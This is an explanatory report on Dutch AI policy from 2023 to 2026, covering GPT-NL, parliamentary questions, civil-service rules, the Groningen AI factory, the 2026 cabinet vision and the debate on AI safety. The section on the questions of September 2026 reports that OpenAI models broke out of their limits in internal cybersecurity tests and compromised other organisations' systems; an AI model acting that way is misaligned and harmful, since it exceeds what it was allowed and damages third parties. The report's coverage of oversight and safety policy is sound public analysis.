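GPT-NL, a publicly funded Dutch language model, was the clearest test of whether the cabinet could do more than regulate. Three non-profit organisations are building it, TNO, SURF and the Netherlands Forensic Institute (NFI). In November 2023 they received €13.5 million from the Economic Affairs ministry's scheme for applied research facilities. The Dutch government wanted the model to reduce dependence on commercial suppliers and to offer a transparent alternative that respects data ownership. Partners who contribute data or knowledge can use it to develop applications, for example in health care, education, security and public services.

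Van Huffelen used the project as the standard example in her answers. She cited it when GroenLinks-PvdA asked about false information, when the VVD asked about European language models, and when D66 asked how much money backed the promise to develop new generations of AI with Dutch and European partners. It was the only funded project she named in her reply to D66.

The cabinet's analysis suggests that GPT-NL cannot compete with the leading models. The cabinet wrote in the vision that scale is essential in generative AI, because half a system is worth much less than half of a whole one, and that Europe offers a chance to reach that scale. For that reason the Netherlands also joined ALT-EDIC, a consortium of EU countries for language technology. GPT-NL's €13.5 million budget is better suited to the narrower aim of testing whether developers can build a useful model using only data they have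 a right to use.

Training data are therefore the most important part of the project. The makers decided to train the model from scratch on material they may lawfully use. In 2025 they agreed with Dutch news publishers, represented by NDP Nieuwsmedia, to include news articles. The same association had complained that the vision paid too little attention to how generative AI affects the news. If publishers are willing to supply their work on agreed terms, developers have less reason to claim they must scrape it.

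This care also takes time. In June 2024 Van Huffelen expected the project, which uses the national supercomputer Snellius, to produce an open model that year and the first applications from 2025, but the makers were still training the model in 2025. Even if it turns out well, public bodies will have to decide whether its cleaner origin makes up for weaker performance, and the vision does not require them to choose GPT-NL.

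### More caution or more speed

The parliamentary committee for digital affairs sent its questions about the vision on 16 February 2024. Van Huffelen answered on 27 June, five days before a new cabinet took office.

GroenLinks-PvdA wanted the most caution. Its members thought the cabinet had described the opportunities and risks at length but had often failed to choose between them. Before the country made full use of the opportunities, they wanted far-reaching regulation of the market behind AI models and firm guarantees that these models serve the public interest. Van Huffelen replied that the EU AI Act requires systems to be safe and to respect fundamental rights before they enter the market, and that the resulting trust would make it easier for companies to adopt them. She did not say whether the government should wait until the rules applied, and its pilots continued in the meantime.

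The centrist party NSC was more worried about the long term. It warned that people could lose control of a generally intelligent system, with consequences ranging from social disruption to a threat to human existence. It asked for a risk-based international AI strategy, like the one the Netherlands already had for cybersecurity, and for domestic measures to limit the damage from future AI. Van Huffelen answered that the government sought the right balance between opportunities and risks and would concentrate on the EU AI Act, but she did not promise a separate strategy. She pointed to talks at the United Nations and to the international AI safety summits, after which some companies had given public safety institutes access to new models before release. The government was also carrying out a motion to identify AI developments that threaten the rule of law.

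D66 pushed the cabinet to move faster, especially in health care. Under the third principle, the cabinet had encouraged AI in care, warned that replacing human contact could be undesirable, and concluded that society should debate the matter. Because the sector was under pressure, D66 wanted the cabinet to promote the technology actively, with due precautions. Van Huffelen agreed that AI was promising for care but again asked for balance between control and room to experiment. She listed guides the Health ministry had produced between 2020 and 2022 and said NL AIC was preparing learning communities.

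The party also noted that the six lines of action had little for start-ups, and Van Huffelen referred it to general innovation schemes and AiNed. When it asked what the ELSA labs and innovation labs had achieved apart from the partnerships themselves, she could not name a result. She replied that more than 70 organisations were taking part in the first five ELSA labs and described what one lab was studying. The innovation labs did not exist yet.

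Both sides had a point. GroenLinks-PvdA and NSC asked for protection that would arrive after the technology, while D66 asked for a decision in a sector where staff shortages also harm people. In her answers, Van Huffelen rarely gave either side a test for when an application's benefits outweigh its risks.

### Rules for civil servants

The government was more specific about its own staff in a provisional position for central government organisations, which it issued in December 2023 and repeated in the vision. Public tools that an organisation has no contract for, such as the free version of a chatbot, generally cannot be shown to comply with privacy and copyright law. Civil servants were therefore not allowed to use them where there was a risk of breaking the law, unless both the supplier and the user could demonstrate compliance.

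For other uses, an organisation first had to assess the risks of each case through a data protection impact assessment and an assessment of the algorithm, such as the human rights impact assessment. It then had to submit the results to its chief information officer and data protection officer for advice. The cabinet stressed that this was not a categorical ban and that it wanted experiments to continue. In practice, though, a civil servant would usually not have been allowed to summarise a document with a free chatbot.

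The other main safeguard is the algorithm register, a public website where government bodies describe the algorithms they use. The cabinet promoted both the register and the human rights assessment after the childcare benefits scandal, in which a risk-scoring algorithm helped select parents for checks. Van Huffelen told the Tweede Kamer that all ministries had agreed to have at least their high-risk algorithms in the register in 2025.

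In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines how the government spends money and carries out policy, published a count of AI systems in central government. It found 433 at 70 organisations. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems, and only 5% of the systems were in the public register.

The ministries' deadline had not yet passed and covered only high-risk algorithms, so the 5% figure is less damning than it looks. The missing risk assessments are more serious, because an organisation that has not assessed a system cannot know whether it is high-risk and so belongs in the register. The count covered all kinds of AI, so it does not measure how well civil servants followed the rule on generative AI, but it does show that assessing systems beforehand was far from routine.

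In April 2025 a government-wide position replaced the provisional one. It also covers municipalities, provinces and other public bodies, and allows them to use generative AI if they assess the risks and comply with the law. The accompanying guidance, which Van Huffelen had promised for after the summer of 2024, helps organisations select and introduce such tools responsibly. The main legal conditions changed little, but the starting point moved from restricting public tools to explaining how organisations can use generative AI.

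## Computing power, foreign dependence and the 2026 cabinet vision

In the 2024 vision, the cabinet treated large AI models mainly as foreign products that Europe would regulate. During 2025, it became more concerned about access to the chips, data centres and models on which Dutch organisations increasingly rely. In a 2025 letter published by the Dutch parliament, the cabinet called AI the focal point of a geopolitical power struggle. It defined its goal, open strategic autonomy, as the EU's ability to protect public interests based on its own insights and choices while working with international partners. In practice, this means keeping enough capacity at home and in Europe to choose freely while staying open to trade.

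### Outside advice and the government's answers

In June 2025 the Adviesraad Internationale Vraagstukken (AIV), which advises the government and parliament on foreign policy, wrote to the foreign minister that foreign policy should treat AI as a matter of power and democratic values as well as technology (AIV, 2025). The cabinet shared much of this view. Its reply described a race between the United States and China, with very large investments aimed at reaching a breakthrough such as artificial general intelligence (AGI) first and then keeping the lead (Tweede Kamer, 2025). In 2019 Ollongren had set such general systems aside as theoretical.

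The AI Deltaplan, whose name alludes to the country's flood defences, followed on 24 November 2025. It called on the Netherlands to act at once to keep control over its own future. It recommended, among other things, a European AI research centre (the ELLIS Institute) and an "AI impact and safety institute" to inform politicians about AI's effects on society. SAPAI had asked NL AIC for a similar research centre proposal six years earlier.

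Willemijn Aerdts, the state secretary for the digital economy and sovereignty, answered questions about the plan from the Tweede Kamer's committee on public spending. In June she wrote that the Delta Instituut was working out both proposals and that the ministry was in contact with it (Aerdts, 2026, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat*). The national budget contained no money to carry out the plan. The government's formal response, *Reactie op het AI Deltaplan en het rapport Europe2031* (2026), came on 6 November, the same day as the 2026 cabinet vision. The response also covered Europe2031, a scenario of what could happen if Europe's AI strategy is not ambitious enough.

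In December 2025, Peter Wennink, the former chief executive of the chip-machine maker ASML, estimated that the Netherlands needed roughly €150 billion to €190 billion in extra public and private investment by 2035, with digitalisation and AI among the priorities. He wanted new public institutions to help finance it. A cabinet letter published by the Tweede Kamer cites both his report and the AI Deltaplan. The cabinet did act on the institutions. IO+'s *Dutch government charts its own AI course with €120 million* (2026) describes two new bodies, the National Agency for Disruptive Innovation and the National Investment Institution, that are meant to make it easier for Dutch AI companies to raise money.

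The spending committee also asked Aerdts whether dependence on American AI companies made the government less willing or less able to regulate AI. She answered no, because the EU AI Act covers every system sold in the EU, wherever it was developed. In the same answer, though, she wrote that the cabinet wanted to make sure nobody could pressure the Netherlands and the EU through their access to AI. A government that fears losing access may hesitate to enforce its rules, even if it can still write them.

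### The AI factory in Groningen

The largest Dutch project for reducing this dependence is an AI factory, an EU co-funded supercomputer for AI with a centre of expertise. In April 2025, *Kamerbrief over uitkomsten verkenning AI-faciliteit in Nederland* (Beljaarts, Bruins and Szabó, 2025) described the plans and funding to parliament, with an attached comparison of three policy options. The government chose to apply for European money for a site in Groningen, in the north of the country, and the bid succeeded that October.

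| Who pays | € million | Share |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 71.7 | 35% |
| Six ministries | 70.9 | 35% |
| The region | 60.0 | 30% |
| Total | 202.6 | 100% |

The EU and the region together add about €1.86 for every euro from the ministries. AiNed has so far attracted less per euro from private partners, although all the money here is public. The project is large by Dutch standards. The ministries' share alone is almost four times the €18 million that the cabinet set aside in 2019 for the supercomputer at SURF, and the total is roughly the size of AiNed's whole budget.

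The factory is meant to give businesses, researchers and public authorities access to powerful computers. This fills a gap in SAPAI, which offered companies little computing power. A small firm training a specialised model on medical scans, for example, could apply for time on the machine and get help from the centre of expertise, so it would not have to rent everything from an American cloud provider. The chips would probably still come from an American designer, so the factory reduces dependence on American cloud providers more than on American chip designers.

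In 2025 the partners aimed to have the supercomputer running in 2027. As of November 2026 the cabinet had yet to present a plan for the factory and an estimate of how much computing power the country needs. IO+ reported that both were due in early 2027. Oddly, the government arranged the money for the supercomputer before it had worked out the national need.

### A much larger "gigafactory"

The European Commission also wants AI gigafactories, computing centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each for training frontier models, the most capable models at any given time. The research firm Ecorys studied what a gigafactory would mean for the Netherlands and found that no Dutch company could yet train such models.

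This finding weakens the case for building a gigafactory, which needs customers who can fill it. If no Dutch company can use it for its main purpose, most of the capacity may go to foreign developers or to running existing models. GPT-NL doesn't change this, because it was never meant to compete at the frontier. Supporters can reply that companies capable of training frontier models will not appear in a country without the computers. That may be true, but such companies would need more than computing power, and the 2024 vision also listed data and talent among the American companies' advantages.

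The government has not committed to a gigafactory of its own. The 2026 cabinet vision includes no separate funding for one, and the cabinet postponed its wider decisions on computing power and data centres to the first quarter of 2027. Besides money, those decisions involve electricity and water, which data centres use in large amounts.

According to Advalvas' *AI kan het onderwijs verbeteren, denkt premier Jetten* (2026), prime minister Rob Jetten nevertheless told the Tweede Kamer during the September budget debate that the country should invest more in infrastructure such as AI factories, because AI offered it enormous opportunities.

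### What the cabinet chose in November 2026

Aerdts sent the cabinet's 28-page *Kabinetsvisie op Artificial Intelligence* (2026) to parliament on 6 November. It opens with the argument that AI is already changing the economy, government and national security, and that today's choices determine how much influence the Netherlands keeps over the technology. The Interior ministry led the work on the 2024 vision, but Economic Affairs is responsible for the new one, as it was for SAPAI.

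The policy has three pillars. The Netherlands should develop and use AI responsibly, secure access to advanced technology without depending on a handful of foreign companies, and steer the transition in line with public values such as fundamental rights and safety. The first and third pillars are largely about values. The only funding in the vision is for the second pillar, which receives €120 million for taking part in a European project to develop new technology and infrastructure and strengthen the AI value chain.

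The cabinet chose five priority sectors where it sees both economic opportunities and social problems that AI could help with: health care, energy, food production, security and high tech. This selection may not narrow the focus much. The Growth Fund committee had criticised AiNed for spreading its work across four fields, and "high tech" could include most of the companies that would apply for support anyway.

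The cabinet is developing a digital marketplace where companies can find tested, reusable AI applications and components. Public bodies are to adopt tools that have already worked elsewhere in government and buy more of them jointly, which would spread development costs. The cabinet also wants to remove obstacles that keep small firms from using AI.

#### Partners abroad

The cabinet wants to work with other EU countries and with four "middle powers": Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. Gore-Langton (2026) reported in *Cabinet sets out AI plan, seeks partners beyond US and China* that the cabinet also seeks "stable and predictable relations" with the United States and China. The Netherlands has joined Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on chips, computing power and AI infrastructure.

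Membership of Pax Silica shows how the cabinet understands autonomy. The cabinet does not expect to replace American technology, so it tries to make the Netherlands a partner that other countries also need. Its strongest advantage is ASML, whose machines are essential for making AI chips and which the cabinet called a "unique asset in the global AI stack". The approach is realistic for a small country, but tying Dutch chip policy more closely to an American-led group may make it harder to use ASML as leverage with the United States.

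#### A timetable of later decisions

Much of the vision consists of decisions that the cabinet still has to take.

| Subject | What is to come | When |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety institute | Advice on whether to set one up | December 2026 |
| Computing power and data centres | National plan | First quarter of 2027 |
| Groningen AI factory | Plan for the factory | Early 2027 |
| European AI project | €120 million | From 2027 |
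| Opportunities and limits of AI | Public consultation through a government website | 2027 and 2028 |
| Journalism | "Media pact", including AI's use of news articles | No date yet |

The consultation could matter for public values, because the cabinet acknowledged that some uses of AI may be technically feasible but undesirable for society. It wants to limit harmful applications, using the EU AI Act as the legal framework. But it plans to ask the public about those limits only after presenting the computing plan, and perhaps after it has started spending the €120 million. People can still influence how organisations use AI, but they will have less say over what the government builds.

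### A vision without a budget

Laurens Dassen, the leader of the pro-European party Volt, called the vision "a toothless tiger". He told the broadcaster NOS that AI should be a top priority and isn't one without a budget. His argument was strong because the vision added no new money. As Gore-Langton pointed out, the cabinet had already set aside the €120 million in September. The cabinet conceded much of Dassen's point in the letter, where it wrote that infrastructure, talent and research needed more "targeted and structural investment" but gave no amounts.

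Some money is available elsewhere. Three days before the vision came out, the finance ministers proposed spending tens of millions of euros more on the police, the public prosecution service and plans for AI, partly to meet the wishes of opposition parties. Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet trekt miljoenen uit voor politie en AI* (2026) described support for the tax plan containing these proposals as uncertain. The cabinet has also reserved €154 million a year for a strategy to attract talent, with AI as one of four focus areas, and €100 million a year from 2028 for adult learning, which can include AI training.

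AI therefore does have a budget, but Dassen is right that the vision does not show how large it is. The same was true of SAPAI, whose larger sums were also for general schemes. However, the cabinet now describes AI as a technology that could change national security and the whole economy, which makes €120 million look small.

### Can AI itself be a threat?

In December 2024 the general and military intelligence services (AIVD and MIVD) and the national coordinator for counterterrorism and security (NCTV) published a joint analysis of AI and national security. They judged that autonomous AI that could gain control over people was not a threat "for the time being", and called the chance that it would affect national security very small. They expected the main danger in the years ahead to come from malicious people deliberately using AI.

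#### The answers of June 2026

The committee on public spending asked Aerdts what the government would do if AI became smarter than humans, and at what point it would stop or further regulate development. Aerdts replied that AI would outperform many people at more and more tasks, and that its impact would grow gradually but steadily. Because nobody can predict the changes exactly, the cabinet did not prepare for one specific scenario. It would follow developments closely, use the opportunities, reduce the risks and adjust its policy as the effects became clear.

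She said there is no limit beyond which AI development becomes illegal. She pointed to the extra duties that the EU AI Act places on developers of the most powerful models, which the Act identifies partly by the computing power used to train them. She added that the EU can adapt the risk categories as the technology changes.

Aerdts's approach depends on AI improving "gradually", so that officials have time to observe the harm, agree on a response and change the rules. If a model gained dangerous abilities within months, officials who waited to see the effects would act too late, and some effects of losing control might be irreversible. The committee had asked specifically about this case, but Aerdts did not say what the government would do.

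She was similarly confident about work. The cabinet did not expect structurally higher unemployment, because earlier automation had not reduced total employment and the number of Dutch jobs was at a record high. That is reasonable evidence about machines that take over some tasks, but weaker evidence about AI that outperforms people at most of them, the subject of the committee's first question.

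#### The questions of September 2026

The debate became more concrete after models from OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, broke out of their limits during internal cybersecurity tests. They compromised other organisations' systems in an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 25 September, Senator Peter Nicolaï of the Party for the Animals submitted a long list of questions to five members of the cabinet. He asked whether the intelligence services should now revise their judgement of December 2024 (Nicolaï, 2026, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*).

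The incidents do not directly refute that judgement, since an AI system that breaks into a computer has not gained control over people. But they are evidence against the expectation that malicious users would be the main source of danger, because in these tests the developer had given the models a legitimate task and the models used harmful methods without being told to.

Nicolaï also saw a legal gap. The government's draft law on the intelligence services defines the AIVD's security task as investigating organisations and people whose goals or activities raise a serious suspicion that they endanger the state. He asked whom the service would investigate if an AI system caused a danger that nobody had intended: the company, its directors, the developers, or the system and the computers it runs on. The word "activities" may allow the AIVD to investigate a developer that meant no harm, but it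 would help less in an emergency if nobody yet knew where the system came from. Nicolaï asked whether the law's provision for urgent investigations would apply if, for example, an autonomous system suddenly attacked vital infrastructure in the Netherlands.

Other members of parliament raised the subject in the same month. Chris Stoffer of the conservative Christian SGP asked about the resignation of a researcher from the AI company Anthropic who had accused the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. Aerdts replied in October, also on behalf of the justice minister, in *Antwoord op vragen van het lid Stoffer over de veiligheidsrisico’s* (2026). Dassen, who had published proposals for AI policy in June, said in EenVandaag's *AI doet steeds meer uit zichzelf* (2026) that he still saw too little urgency in the cabinet. In its *Reactie op de initiatiefnota ‘Hoe de politiek richting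 moet geven aan AI’* (2026), the government agreed with him that AI's impact would keep growing and wrote that the country should use the opportunities while keeping control of the effects.

The security services warned more urgently about attacks by people. On 24 September, seven organisations, including the police and the public prosecution service, warned in the AIVD's *AI versnelt de dreiging* (2026) that AI was making cyberattacks larger, more complex and more frequent. They called on the leaders of organisations to prioritise cybersecurity. The cabinet is preparing an action programme on digital resilience.

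### Stronger commitments abroad

Jetten went further in international statements than Aerdts had in June. On 21 September he and 21 other leaders signed an appeal to keep AI under human direction, oversight and control (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). They asked for mandatory testing before companies deploy a model and for independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. They also wanted UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds.

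This is not a ban, so it does not contradict what Aerdts told the Tweede Kamer. But it accepts that some levels of capability should trigger a collective response, whereas in June the cabinet relied on following developments and the EU AI Act. A few days later, in *Speech by Prime Minister Rob Jetten at the United Nations General Assembly*, Jetten (2026) asked whether a small group of companies and countries should make all the decisions on AI while the rest looked on. He wanted countries to decide together through the UN.

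On 9 November, three days after the vision, the Netherlands joined eight other countries and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, in a declaration on advanced AI. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) mentions misaligned models and loss of control. The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format. Developers promised mechanisms to shut down their models, including during training and internal use. Governments promised safe channels for whistleblowers and recognised the value of sharing information about serious incidents.

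The commitment on internal use is important because the OpenAI incidents happened in tests, while Aerdts had described the EU AI Act mainly as rules for systems on the European market. The declaration is weak on enforcement because it contains no penalties, several of its promises apply only "where appropriate", and neither the American nor the Chinese government signed it.

### The proposed safety institute

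During the September budget debate, Jetten responded positively to Dassen's proposal for a Dutch AI safety institute. According to Nieuws.nl's *Jetten wil ook AI-veiligheidsinstituut in Nederland* (2026), he preferred to set it up with countries that already have one, such as France, the United Kingdom and Germany. The cabinet was more cautious in its November vision, writing that it was exploring whether to establish an institute, with an advisory report due in December 2026.

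The advisers have to settle what the institute would do. The British AI Security Institute, which the cabinet is using as its example, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. The Delta Instituut proposes something closer to a research body that informs politicians about the effects of AI on society. Such a body would be cheaper and could start without the cooperation of AI companies, but it could not check a developer's statement that a new model is safe. Testing requires scarce specialists, a lot of computing power and early access to models, and American companies have little reason to give that access to every small country separately. Jetten's preference for a joint institute therefore makes sense, provided Dutch staff take part in the tests and the government can see the results.
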